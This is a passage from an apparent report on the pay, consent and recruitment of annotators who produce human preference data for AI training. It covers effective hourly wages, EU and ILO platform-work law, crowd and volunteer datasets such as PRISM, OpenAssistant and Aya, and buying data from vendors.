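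Rejected work lowers the figure further. Some platforms let a buyer inspect the finished work, refuse to pay for it and still keep it. In Berg's survey, 94 per cent of workers said they had had work rejected or gone unpaid at least once. If a buyer refuses to pay for a tenth of the annotator's tasks, the annotator earns $9 for the same 78 minutes, and the effective rate falls to $6.92 an hour.

Unpaid training lowers hourly earnings most on short projects. Suppose an annotator completes two hours of unpaid training and then makes 25 comparisons, about the average number kept per contributor in HelpSteer3-Preference. Each comparison takes ten minutes, paid at a nominal $10 an hour. The annotator earns $41.67 for just over six hours in all, or $6.76 an hour. Someone who made 250 comparisons after the same training would earn $9.54 an hour. Unless the buyer pays for training, contributors will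 earn less per hour when the work is divided among many people than when a few people do it all, even at the same advertised rate.

Another problem with paying by the task is that the buyer has to guess how long each task takes. If the target is $13 an hour and the median annotator needs ten minutes for a comparison, the price comes to $2.17. An annotator who takes 15 minutes earns $8.68 an hour, before counting unpaid time. Half of the annotators are slower than the median, and some of them may be slow because they read both answers properly.

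Díaz and colleagues collected measurements from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowd platform, that show how far effective pay can fall. One study found median pay of $3.76 an hour, or $2.83 once the researchers counted unpaid work. The difference implies roughly 20 unpaid minutes per paid hour, close to Berg's 18. Other work put the median nearer $2 and found that only 4 per cent of workers earned more than $7.25, the federal minimum wage. All of these figures are from 2022 or earlier and describe a general crowd of workers, so they are a poor guide to what a lawyer or a programmer earns today for judging model answers.

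### What employment status changes

An employee can be much better off than a contractor with the same effective hourly pay. Employees usually get overtime pay, wages during compulsory training, sick pay and notice before the job ends, while contractors get only what their contract provides. Katya's first project with Mercor ended within days, and her next one began with an evening induction. An employer would normally have to pay staff for such an induction and couldn't usually dismiss them overnight because a client had changed its plans. The bonuses Outlier workers described for 200 tasks in 24 hours would also look different if the law required overtime pay.

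Misclassification means treating someone who is legally an employee as an independent contractor. It seems to be common. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a European Commission estimate that platforms wrongly classify one in five of their workers as contractors. That estimate includes couriers and drivers as well as online workers, so the share among annotators could be higher or lower.

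A buyer can calculate the value of some of the benefits that contractors lack. An employee with four weeks' paid leave works 48 weeks a year and gets paid for 52, so a contractor needs about 8.3 per cent more per hour to earn the same for the same work. Contractors also pay for their own equipment and often for their own insurance. These costs can take up much of their pay. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, about a third of the French minimum wage. An annotator's expenses are probably lower, since the job requires a computer and an internet connection rather than a scooter, but a buyer who compares a contractor's gross fee with an employee's minimum wage still overstates the contractor's pay.

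Notice and sick pay are harder to convert into an hourly supplement because they matter most to the people who need them. An extra dollar an hour doesn't help much if the work stops on the second day. Annotators get these protections only if the contract includes them or the law treats annotators as employees.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, makes it easier for platform workers to prove that they are employees. If the facts of the work indicate direction and control, the law presumes an employment relationship, even if the contract calls the worker something else. The platform then has to prove otherwise.

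A company counts as a platform if it meets four conditions. It provides a service at least partly at a distance by electronic means, it does so at a customer's request, it organises paid work by individuals as an essential part of the service, and it uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. The work itself can be done online. In *EU Platform Work Directive*, an article from the employers' law firm Littler, Parekh and Bell expect the definition to reach well beyond delivery apps, for example to online freelance platforms. Outlier, which distributes tasks online and captures workers' screens on some projects, appears to fit the definition. A university that recruits thirty annotators by email and supervises them in person almost certainly doesn't.

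The directive applies to work that people do inside the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters, so a Parisian vendor wouldn't have to follow it for the annotators in Nairobi, Manila and San Francisco. The duties fall on the platform, not on the laboratory that buys the data. If the platform hires through a subcontractor, EU states must ensure that the subcontractor's workers get the same protection, where appropriate by making both companies liable.

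The directive affects pay through employment status rather than by setting a wage. An annotator whom a court recognises as an employee gains whatever minimum wage, leave and sick pay national law provides. Other rules also cover contractors. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons when an automated system has contributed to a refusal to pay. These rules matter for income. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later found to have done nothing wrong.

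The directive could also produce better figures on pay. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, authorities and workers' representatives will be able to ask a platform for the average weekly hours and average income of its regular workers, and the platform must update these figures at least every six months. Dividing income by hours would give a rough hourly rate. This would equal effective hourly pay only if the platform counted training and waiting as work, and an average would not show how little the lowest-paid workers earn.

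The presumption's effect is uncertain because each country applies its own definition of employment. Ogletree Deakins notes that it also doesn't apply automatically in tax, criminal or social security cases. Parekh and Bell quote an Irish lawyer who expects platforms to rebut the presumption in many cases, and a French lawyer who expects more lawsuits because workers will no longer carry the burden of proof. In Spain, the directive could affect annotators more than couriers, because a 2021 law already presumes that couriers are employees. That law covers only delivery, while the directive extends to professional services.

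EU states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four did so, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* ("Only four countries complied by the deadline"; Haász, 2026) lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted the same countries except Lithuania. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into effect. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

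A directive works mainly through national legislation, so an annotator in Tallinn can use the new presumption against a private platform, but one in Berlin can't yet. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries for delay, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a separate directive on whistle-blowers. For contracts already running on 2 December 2026, the presumption covers only the period from that date, so annotators can't use it to claim back pay for earlier years.

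### ILO Convention 193

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers negotiate labour standards, adopted the first treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. The ILO's *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026), or Convention 193, covers work done online or in a fixed place, by employees or the self-employed. Its definitions don't name data labelling but are broad enough to include it, since they cover any paid service that a platform organises at a customer's request using automated decision-making.

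Annotators who are employees would gain most. A country that ratifies the convention must ensure that they earn at least the applicable minimum wage, not counting tips, and are reimbursed for expenses as national law provides. For the self-employed, the country must only consider whether to extend these guarantees, so it could decide against doing so and still comply. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, calls this requirement a clear step forward because international labour law had long contained little on self-employed people's pay. De Stefano, a law professor, assisted the workers' side in the negotiations and reads the text generously.

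The convention gives everyone it covers a right to be paid in full and on time, but only the amount due under the law or the contract. Paying a contractor an agreed two dollars an hour on time would satisfy that clause. The rule on classification therefore matters as much for pay as the clauses on pay. Countries must classify workers mainly by the facts of their work, and De Stefano argues that a worker who can't negotiate prices or build up clients independently shouldn't lose protection because of a label in the contract. However, the ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* confirms that the convention prescribes no particular status and leaves self-employment lawful.

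Convention 193 suits cross-border annotation better than the EU directive in one respect, since any ILO member country can ratify it. If Kenya ratified it, Kenya would have to apply it to people doing platform work there, even for a company in San Francisco. The terms of their work should "preferably" come under Kenyan law, which would help annotators whose contracts require disputes to go to a distant court. Enforcing a judgment against a foreign company with no office in Kenya could still be difficult.

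The convention isn't yet in force. It takes effect twelve months after two countries have registered their ratifications, so June 2027 is the earliest date, and it will bind only countries that ratify. Those countries may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers after consulting employers and unions. The conference adopted the text by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, counting delegates for employers and workers as well as governments. Bot Populi, an online publication, reports that the governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against it and that fourteen others abstained, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom. Littler, in *ILO adopts convention governing platform workers*, considers ratification unlikely in the United States but likely in dozens of other countries.

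Neither the directive nor the convention currently guarantees anything to the three annotators comparing answers about sleep. Their earnings depend on national law, which may not protect contractors, and on what the company agrees to pay.

### Market rates and flexible contracts

Companies can defend paying the local market rate by arguing that an annotator in Nairobi who accepts it presumably prefers the work to the alternatives. If a company had to pay San Francisco's minimum wage everywhere, it would lose much of its reason to hire in Nairobi. It might hire in San Francisco or switch to AI feedback instead, and the annotator could end up with no work. Very high pay also complicates consent, since people find it harder to refuse a disturbing task or an intrusive background check when no other job pays nearly as well.

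Flexible contracts have advantages for some annotators. Díaz and colleagues cite research on mothers who choose crowdwork because they can fit it around childcare, and on people whose health or disability keeps them at home. A standard employment contract with fixed shifts could exclude them. Many annotators also work for several platforms or have another job. A specialist who judges chemistry answers for three hours a month may not want to become an employee.

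Market rates are a fair guide only if both sides can bargain, and annotators often can't. The platform sets the price, and the buyer may decide whether to pay after seeing the work and may block workers who complain. Berg's survey also casts doubt on the flexibility that drew many workers to crowdwork, because competition for tasks pushes them to stay online for long hours looking for the next one. A worker who has to watch a screen all evening in case a task appears is only formally free to decline it.

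The warning about lost jobs is strongest as an objection to equal pay, because a single global rate could multiply wages in the poorest countries. It is a much weaker objection to paying people for all the hours they work. A human preference costs about a dollar, and even if all of that went to the annotator, paying for Berg's 18 minutes would add only 30 cents. A buyer who already pays far more for human judgments than AI feedback would cost is unlikely to give them up over that increase.

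Flexible work can be paid decently and predictably. A contractor can choose when to work and still have a guaranteed hourly minimum, paid training and compensation for a cancelled project, because a buyer can write these into the contract. But a contract can't easily replace the public protections that come with employment, such as unemployment insurance and a labour inspectorate. If a platform controls people's hours and methods as an employer would, the better remedy is to employ them.

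### A standard that a buyer could write down

A local living wage, or the legal minimum where that is higher, is the most defensible pay floor for a buyer to adopt now. It protects annotators in Nairobi from a minimum wage that is too low to live on, without making the decision to hire there depend on prices in San Francisco. Buyers who can afford more could pay everyone the same rate wherever they live, especially for specialist work, where the pool of suitable people is small and international. The floor should apply whatever the annotator's legal status, since contractors have the same living costs as employees.

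The terms below would fit on a page and could go into a vendor contract or the instructions for a crowd project.

1. For each place where contributors work, the buyer pays at least the legal minimum hourly wage or a published local living wage, whichever is higher. The contract states both figures with their source and date, and the buyer updates them every year.
2. The floor applies to effective hourly pay. Hours include training, qualification tests, reading instructions, corrections and any waiting that the project requires. For time spent searching for tasks, the buyer adds an allowance based on a timed sample, or 30 per cent until it has one.
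3. A buyer who pays by the task times real contributors before setting the price. At the end of each pay period, it tops up anyone who fell below the floor, counting up to twice the median time for each task so that nobody gains by leaving a timer running.
4. The buyer pays for all work that contributors do in good faith, including work it decides not to use. If it suspects fraud, a person reviews the case and gives written reasons before anyone withholds money.
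5. Contractors receive a supplement on top of the floor for paid leave, equipment and the social contributions that an employer would otherwise make.
6. If the buyer cancels a project early, it pays for the hours it has already scheduled, or for one week at the contributor's usual hours if it has scheduled none.
7. The same terms bind every vendor and subcontractor, and the buyer makes up any shortfall. Each vendor reports effective hourly pay by country every three months, giving the median and the level below which the lowest-paid tenth of contributors fall.

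## Recruiting contributors directly: paid crowd platforms and volunteers

A company or university that recruits contributors without a vendor can write the consent form, set the pay and answer complaints itself. It can pay people through a crowd platform or ask for volunteers. Teams have built public alignment datasets both ways, and they have explained their recruitment in far more detail than the large laboratories have.

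### Finding and screening paid contributors

On Prolific, a researcher posts a study with a description, an expected duration and a payment, and sets filters such as country or education. The platform offers the study to people whose profiles match. Those who accept it read the consent form, do the task and submit their work. The platform pays them once the researcher approves it. Approvals and rejections stay on a worker's record and affect which studies they can join later.

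Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people this way in late 2023 for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants answered a survey about themselves and how they thought an AI model should behave, and were then asked to have six conversations with language models. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". These ratings are easy to turn into preference data, since the higher-rated of two answers is the preferred one. Participants chose their own topics, but the researchers wanted to record disagreement, so they required some conversations to be about the participant's values and others about an issue that divides people where the participant lives. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

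An open invitation would have attracted mostly British and American participants, so Kirk and colleagues ran 33 separate studies, nearly every one limited to a single country. They matched the British and American samples to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, and offered no more than 100 places in any other country. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38, but 48 per cent lived in the United States or Britain. All 6,584 eligible workers in Africa were in South Africa. Nobody in the dataset lived in Kenya, Nigeria, India or the Philippines, so the annotators in Nairobi and Manila who compared answers about sleep probably could not have joined.

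Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, used Prolific for a narrower purpose, to help train AI agents (models that act on a user's behalf) to keep sensitive information private. Each annotator read a short story and a user's instruction, compared two messages that an agent might send, and marked whether either leaked something sensitive or left out something useful. In one item, an agent emails a school about a boy's eye test, and both drafts mention his mother's money troubles. The researchers kept 3,516 annotations of 1,350 pairs, from 599 annotators in more than 20 countries. Each annotator could judge at most six pairs, so that no one person's sense of privacy would dominate the dataset.

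PrivacyAlign's annotators needed a degree, at least 200 earlier submissions and an approval rate of 99 per cent. A third rejection would exclude somebody with exactly 200 submissions, even if it was unfair. The number of earlier tasks required varies widely between studies. On Mechanical Turk, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) required 100, *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) required 1,000 and *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) required 5,000.

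The main argument against these thresholds, made in *Possible Stories* (2022), is that workers mostly have to take badly paid tasks to reach them. A researcher who pays well but requires 5,000 earlier tasks therefore still benefits from other people's underpayment. *Possible Stories* instead opened a short qualifying task to everyone on Mechanical Turk. This is fairer and tests the skill the job requires, but the buyer should pay workers for taking the test and will have more tests to mark.

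### Telling people what they are agreeing to

PRISM's consent form meets most of the conditions for valid consent. Participants learned the purpose of the study, what both stages involved, and that the models might produce biased or harmful text. The form also stated that the researchers would publish the answers under numbers instead of names. It gave contact details for complaints, including those of the Oxford ethics committee that approved the study. Participants could withdraw their data for 14 days after submitting it. Kirk and colleagues also offered to remove a person's entries after publication, within 30 days of confirming that person's identity.

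The form is weaker on pay and on commercial use. Anyone who stopped partway through a stage lost the payment for that stage, which gave people a reason to continue a conversation they no longer wanted. Participants also read that their data would be used for research, but the published licence lets anyone, including a company, use their writing to develop AI models. Many may not have minded, but the researchers didn't ask. One sentence explaining that companies might train commercial products on the answers would have solved this problem.

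Some PRISM conversations concern workplace disputes and intimate relationships, so a colleague or former partner may appear in them without their consent, like the neighbour in Katya's record. Kirk and colleagues searched the texts with software that detects telephone numbers and email addresses, then checked all 167 flagged passages by participants and found no personal details. But this search would miss a story that a colleague could recognise, and the risk is probably greatest for people such as the one participant who lived in Iceland. PrivacyAlign largely avoids this problem because models generated its scenarios, starting from first names drawn at random from American baby-name records.

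Even a well-written consent form can't protect workers who never see it. In one experiment for *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, participants on Mechanical Turk mistakenly weren't given the consent form that the researchers' university ethics board had approved. The researchers reported the error, and the board let them use the data. The board could judge that the study had done no harm, but it couldn't consent on the participants' behalf. A simple safeguard is to lock the task until the worker ticks a box under the form, and to store a record of the tick with the data.

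A consent form takes little effort compared with the rest of the work. The study in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* was exempt from ethics review, but the 33 people who played a language game with a model still had to accept a consent form that covered publication, the risks of taking part and the encryption of their worker IDs.

### What the work paid

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues set pay at £9 an hour wherever a participant lived. That was several times the minimum wage in South Africa but less than Britain's, which was then £10.42 for people aged 23 and over. Actual pay was probably slightly lower than £9 an hour. The researchers estimated the cost at £14,850, or £9.90 a person, and the task took 70 minutes on average. If everyone received a flat £9.90, someone who took the average time earned about £8.49 an hour.

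PrivacyAlign's annotators earned £10 an hour when the British minimum wage for adults was above £12. Workers on these platforms are usually not employees, so neither rate was necessarily unlawful. But for contributors in Britain, both rates fall short of a floor set at the legal minimum where the contributor lives. They also leave out the time people spend looking for studies. If Prolific's workers spend as much unpaid time as those in Berg's survey, £10 an hour comes to £7.69. The loss is probably greater for a short assignment of six items than for a 70-minute session, because the worker has to look for the next job sooner.

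Smaller academic studies show how a buyer can get closer to a target hourly wage. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* timed a pilot group and set the fee so that the median participant would earn $15 an hour. One version of the study took people about half as long as another, so it paid $3.75 instead of $7.50. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* had the same target but also timed workers with a script during the task and paid bonuses by hand where earnings fell short. The second method is better for slow workers, because a fee based on the median underpays them.

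A price that was fair at the start can also stop being fair. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* paid workers $0.81 a game plus a bonus for winning, an estimated $13 an hour overall. By the end of the study, the model had become fairly good at the game, and the same prices yielded closer to $23 an hour. For preference data, hourly pay could easily fall instead. As models improve, their answers tend to become longer and the differences between them harder to see, so each comparison takes more time. Anyone who buys comparisons in weekly batches would have to keep checking how long the work takes.

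### A few regular workers or thousands of visitors

For its 2022 dataset HH-RLHF, Anthropic relied on about 30 selected workers (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The researchers recruited them on Upwork and from the American "Masters" on Mechanical Turk, workers Amazon selects for their strong records. They intended to pay well above California's minimum wage, a more generous standard than PRISM's, but that intention doesn't establish what workers effectively earned per hour.

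According to Kirk and colleagues, 28 US residents gave more than 80 per cent of HH-RLHF's feedback. If that share also holds for the published comparisons, they averaged at least 4,700 comparisons each, compared with six per annotator for PrivacyAlign. Regular workers learn the instructions once, have a steadier income, and are easy to reach when the developer needs judgments on a new version of the model.

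The drawback is that so few people decided what counted as good behaviour. Bai and colleagues let workers use their own common sense to define "helpful" and "harmless", which in practice left the definitions to 28 Americans, none over 54. That matters a great deal for a question about abortion or immigration, though it may not matter much for one about sleep, where most people want roughly the same thing from an answer.

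It is also hard to recruit enough one-off participants for a large dataset. The PRISM participants who held conversations rated about 19 sets of answers each. At that pace, matching Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons would take about 73,000 people, two-thirds of the 111,572 fluent English speakers that Kirk and colleagues counted on Prolific in 2023. At six judgments each, it would take 236,000 people, more than twice that total. Matching HelpSteer3-Preference's 121,000 judgments is more realistic, since it would take about 6,200 people at PRISM's pace.

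The small studies show that pilots, consent forms and top-up payments work with a few dozen or a few hundred people, but not that a team could check bonuses by hand for 6,000 workers, answer all their complaints or retain them for a year. Most of the studies also required only fluent English and some patience from contributors, so they don't suggest that a crowd platform could supply enough chemists or lawyers at $15 an hour.

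For general preference data, a mixture is probably best. A standing group of a few hundred people from many countries could do most of the comparisons under contracts with guaranteed hours, and larger one-off samples of people could cover the questions on which values differ.

### How volunteer projects work

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers built a public dataset for an open alternative to ChatGPT. Anyone could join through a website, where they learned that their contributions would become public. The site divided the work into small tasks, so even someone who did only one added something usable. Volunteers could write an opening prompt, reply as the assistant or the user, label a message, or rank several replies.

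The project did not screen volunteers at the start, so it depended on them to check one another. Three people reviewed each prompt and each reply, and the site removed messages that several users had marked as spam. Human moderators examined messages flagged for hate speech or personal information, and could delete everything a user had posted. A "Trollboard" listed the users with the most complaints and downvotes so that moderators knew whose posts to check. The organisers banned people who pasted in answers from ChatGPT.

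Volunteers earned points instead of money. They earned more for writing an assistant's reply than for writing a prompt, but received many of the reply's points only if other people later ranked it highly. Leaderboards showed the top scorers by day, week and month. Contributors could choose whether to be named in a public list of acknowledgements, which is sensible when some people want recognition and others would rather not have their name attached to a dataset.

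The volunteers wrote 152,867 messages in 35 languages and gave 461,292 quality ratings to these and the project's 8,576 synthetic messages. Writing prompts was so popular that the organisers ran a lottery to decide which ones to continue. Of the 66,497 conversations, 52,159 never got beyond the opening message and only 10,968 were complete. Unlike a paid project, which can assign people to dull tasks, a volunteer project has to make those tasks attractive or accept that many will remain unfinished.

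OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked answers that other people had written, while OpenAI's annotators ranked the model's own answers. Köpf and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why reinforcement learning helped their models less than it helped InstructGPT. Volunteers could rank a model's answers instead, but they would have to return for each new version.

Aya, a project led by the AI company Cohere's research arm, Cohere For AI, asked volunteers for demonstration data in languages that existing datasets neglected. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus et al., 2024) reports 2,997 registered users in 119 countries and 204,114 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages. Contributors wrote new pairs, corrected existing ones or rated other people's work. They earned two points for an original pair and up to three for checking and editing one. They could filter the leaderboards by language, so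 Yoruba speakers, for example, could see how their own group was doing.

Aya had to adapt its site to reach people across the world. It first let people sign in only through Discord, a chat service, but added Google accounts after finding that Discord was unavailable or little used in some countries. The site also had to work on phones, which 46 per cent of users relied on. Sending even small thank-you gifts could be expensive. Singh and colleagues mention a shipping cost of $294 for a T-shirt.

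### Who volunteered, and why

Volunteers were in some respects an even narrower group than Prolific's workers. In a survey of 270 OpenAssistant contributors, 89 per cent were men and the median age was 26. About half of PRISM's participants were men, and a fifth were 55 or older. The OpenAssistant survey reached only 2 per cent of the volunteers, through the project's Discord channel, so it mostly describes the most enthusiastic. Those volunteers matter most, though, because a small number of very active users contributed a large share of the data. English and Spanish dominated the dataset because the project grew out of an English-speaking programming community and because well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning publicised it.

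Aya had a better gender balance, with 68 per cent men and 28.5 per cent women, though more than two-thirds of its users were between 18 and 35. Its geography was almost the reverse of PRISM's. Asian languages received 58.8 per cent of contributions and African languages 27.4 per cent, while European, Latin American and other languages shared the remaining 13.8 per cent. European languages had made up 42 of the 101 that the organisers first hoped to cover. A volunteer project can therefore reach people whom a crowd platform misses, if it offers something they want.

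Volunteers' motives are harder to establish. OpenAssistant's contributors gave many different reasons for joining, and 41 per cent had never worked on a community project before. About 62 per cent found the tasks enjoyable, 41 per cent found them repetitive, and almost 96 per cent were glad they had taken part. People who disliked the work had probably left before the survey, so the last figure doesn't measure how a typical volunteer felt. Singh and colleagues suggest that Aya's contributors differed in how much free time they had, in their attitudes to sharing data and in how badly they thought existing technology served their language.

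Some volunteers may have hoped for better technology in their language but did not get it right away. Wolof, a West African language, was not in the original plan, but its speakers contributed enough for the dataset to include it. *Aya Model* (2024) explains that the developers had to exclude Wolof when they trained their own model on the data. Other developers can still use the Wolof examples.

### Employees and voters

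In 2023 the software company Databricks released Dolly, a set of about 15,000 demonstrations in eight categories, all written by its own employees. An employee may be happy to help, but a request from an employer is harder to refuse than one from a stranger on Discord, and European regulators distrust consent at work for that reason. Dolly is better understood as paid work than as volunteering. Salaries, probably well above any crowd rate at a software company, covered any examples written during working hours, though any written in the evening were unpaid overtime.

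Public comparison sites such as Chatbot Arena collect preference data from people who may not think of themselves as contributors. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. In return, visitors use the models for free. A vote takes seconds and is part of something the person wanted to do anyway, so an hourly wage would make little sense. Consent is a bigger problem than pay, because people who come to try out a chatbot rarely study the terms, and their questions may reveal far more about them than their votes do. If a site allows voting without an account, its operators can't later find a person's votes to delete them.

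These voters represent the public poorly. Kirk and colleagues describe the users of Chatbot Arena and similar collections as narrow communities especially interested in coding and other practical tasks. Unlike PRISM, such sites generally don't collect demographic information about voters, so a developer can't correct for the imbalance.

### Gift or free labour

Companies can use much of this unpaid work for profit. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia point out that OpenAssistant's licence, like HH-RLHF's, allows commercial use, although they consider the quality controls behind both datasets limited. Aya's licence is equally permissive. People disagree about whether the volunteers made a gift to the public or worked for nothing for companies that could easily have paid them.

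One reason to call the volunteers' work on OpenAssistant a gift is that they knew it would train models. Kandpal and Raffel (2025) argue in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* that developers owe money to the people whose writing trains their models. They estimate that paying people even $3.85 an hour to write the training text of 64 language models would have cost at least ten times as much as training them. Yet they treat OpenAssistant differently from text scraped off the web, because its contributors chose to create something new and knew how it would be used. They also accept that an open licence arguably lessens the duty to pay.

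Open data also benefits people who could not have bought it. Before OpenAssistant, a few laboratories owned most human preference data, so university researchers had little to study. Bai and colleagues, who worked at one of those laboratories, argued that alignment data should be a public good and that its makers should keep it separate from commercial data. Volunteers write for Wikipedia on similar terms, and few of them consider it exploitation when a search engine displays their sentences.

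Critics can accept all of this and still object to how the benefits are divided. Kirk and colleagues call even their own paid participants' involvement "thin", because those people have no power over how companies' models behave and no guaranteed share of the profits. Volunteers lack both too, and they don't receive the £9 an hour that those participants were paid. Even when volunteers know that a company may profit from their contributions, the exchange is still unequal, particularly if the company gives nothing back to the project.

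A large company could easily have paid OpenAssistant's volunteers, who completed more than 625,000 tasks. If the average task took three minutes, which is only a guess, they gave about 31,000 hours, worth roughly $470,000 at $15 an hour. By comparison, Interconnects guessed that Meta spent at least $10–20 million on the preference data for Llama 2. OpenAssistant had no such budget, and the dataset would probably not exist if it had been required to pay contributors.

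Unpaid work also affects people who never volunteered. Only those with spare time and a secure income can volunteer many hours, which may help explain why the contributors were so young and so often male. Free data could also weaken the bargaining position of paid annotators whose work it replaces, but this effect seems to have been small, since companies still pay high prices for specialist judgments.

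A non-commercial licence would stop companies from using the data without paying, and the project could sell them a separate licence and share the income among contributors. But the project would need everyone's payment details and a rule for dividing the money, and small companies might not use the data. The gift argument is the stronger one for an independent project whose volunteers understand the licence, but it is much weaker for a company that asks the public to improve a product it intends to sell.

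### When volunteering meets a fair-pay standard

Volunteers are unpaid, which puts them below any hourly pay floor, so a fair-pay standard needs an explicit exception to include them. The exception should cover people who could refuse without losing anything they depend on, such as a job, a university grade or access to a service. They should decide how much to do, without quotas or deadlines. The organisers should tell them plainly, before they start, that companies may profit from the data, and should release the finished dataset to everyone.

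Some volunteers do regular work that a buyer would normally pay for, such as moderating flagged messages every evening or writing hundreds of answers a month. A project with any money should offer them the same minimum pay as other annotators, and let them decline it.

OpenAssistant comes close to meeting these conditions, but it relied on a small group of very active users. Aya meets most of them too, but a company's research arm ran it, so contributors had more reason to ask who would benefit. Dolly qualifies only as paid work. Votes on a comparison site can qualify if the site explains next to the voting button that it may publish or sell the votes. A developer that wants data for its own closed model can't use the exception and should pay contributors.

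| | Paid crowd platform | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | a form before the task, as detailed as the researcher makes it | a notice on joining, which must mention commercial use |
| Pay | £9–10 an hour in PRISM and PrivacyAlign, with no allowance for time spent searching | none, apart from points, public credit and use of the finished dataset |
| Contributors | adults with a good record on the platform, many of them in the United States and Britain | mostly young men, but from more countries when the project serves neglected languages |
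| Scale | PRISM: 1,500 people, 8,011 conversations; PrivacyAlign: 599 people, 3,516 annotations | OpenAssistant: over 13,500 people, 152,867 messages; Aya: 2,997 registered users, 204,114 pairs |
| Main weakness | pay can fall below the local minimum, and much of the world can't join | enthusiasm determines who takes part and which tasks get done |

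## Buying data from a vendor and checking how its workers are treated

A company that needs chemists one month and Korean speakers the next will usually buy its data from a vendor. The vendor recruits, trains and pays the annotators, and delivers their judgments to the buyer. It also writes the terms they accept, sets their rates and handles their complaints, so their consent and fair pay depend mostly on the vendor. The buyer may never learn the annotators' names. To find out how they are treated, it has to ask the vendor for evidence, preferably before signing a contract.

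### How a purchase works

A purchase begins with a specification of who may do the work and what a finished task contains. Laboratories rarely publish theirs, but Wang and colleagues published the guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference. Annotators first flagged tasks that nobody should rate, such as prompts that contained a real person's address or asked for medical advice. They rated each of two answers on five scales, explained its helpfulness in 50 to 250 words, chose the better answer and justified the choice in a sentence or two. They could use a search engine but not an AI model. This takes far longer than just picking the better answer, so a vendor needs instructions this detailed before it can quote a sensible price per comparison.

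In the pilot that follows, a small group of annotators completes a trial batch. The buyer reads the results, both sides correct the instructions, and the vendor times the work to set a price. The full dataset then arrives in batches, often weekly, as Meta's did for Llama 2. The buyer checks each batch and accepts it or sends some of it back for correction.

Lambert's *Lecture 8* puts a typical contract with several batches at about $500,000. At the prices in Lambert's textbook, that would buy 500,000 comparisons at a dollar each, or 50,000 from specialists at ten dollars each. The early batches are partly an experiment, because the buyer and vendor are still narrowing down the goals and the method, and the buyer throws out much of the data.

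Much of that waste comes from instructions that changed after annotators had followed them. The rule that a buyer pays for all good-faith work, used or not, therefore matters most at this stage.

Changes to the instructions can also lower pay after production starts. People across the industry described the same cycle to the reporter who wrote the article about Katya, which The Verge and New York Magazine published in English in 2026 and a Chinese-language site reposted as *你可能會是下個目標* ("You Could Be Next"). A laboratory finds that its model is weak at chemistry, for example, and pays a vendor to find chemists. They produce a batch, then stop while the laboratory tests how the data affects the model. The laboratory then asks for something slightly different, the new tasks take longer, and the vendor's cost estimate turns out to be wrong. The vendor responds by cutting pay or pressing people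 to work faster.

Annotators' hourly pay can fall even when the price per task stays the same. If new instructions lengthen a comparison from 10 minutes to 15, the annotator's hourly rate falls by a third. Restoring it would require paying 50% more per task, and under a fixed-price contract the vendor would have to cover the increase from its margin.

A vendor may find or manage annotators through other companies. Katya first saw the work in an advertisement from Crossing Hurdles, which referred her to Mercor. Scale has used a staffing firm, HireArt, and some vendors pass whole projects to smaller organisations abroad. Each company may take a share of the price and apply its own terms, so the buyer's pay floor has to apply to all of them.

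Some buyers can demand much more from vendors than others. Lambert explains that vendors have a limited supply of annotators and favour customers with big budgets and well-known names, so a university with one small order has little power to demand pay records. But according to *You Could Be Next*, vendors compete for contracts worth tens of millions of dollars from about half a dozen AI companies. Those companies could probably improve conditions across the industry by requiring vendors to treat workers better as part of any contract.

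### What Nvidia disclosed about its annotators

Lambert calls Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets the best examples of open human preference data released with an account of how the makers collected it. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Nvidia bought data from two vendors. Scale AI recruited and managed the annotators for general questions, science and code, and Translated, a translation company, did the same for languages other than English.

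According to Wang and colleagues, Scale and Translated both completed an ethical review before the work began and obtained every annotator's consent to use the data for training models. Scale set pay based on the project, the skills it required and the regional cost of living, and posted the rates on its platform. It said it drew on the Anker methodology, a standard way of estimating living wages. Translated guaranteed its active annotators at least their local minimum wage. It also limited new sign-ups and matched people with jobs, which reduces the unpaid time they spend searching. Its contracts didn't waive annotators' right to legal recourse.

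Readers can check some of this account by downloading the judgments, reading the guidelines and seeing where the annotators lived. The United States supplied 57 per cent of the annotators for general questions, 59 per cent for science and 25 per cent for code, where India supplied 20 per cent and Egypt 15 per cent. Wang and colleagues describe how the vendors set pay but don't report any rates or hours worked, so outsiders can't calculate effective hourly pay.

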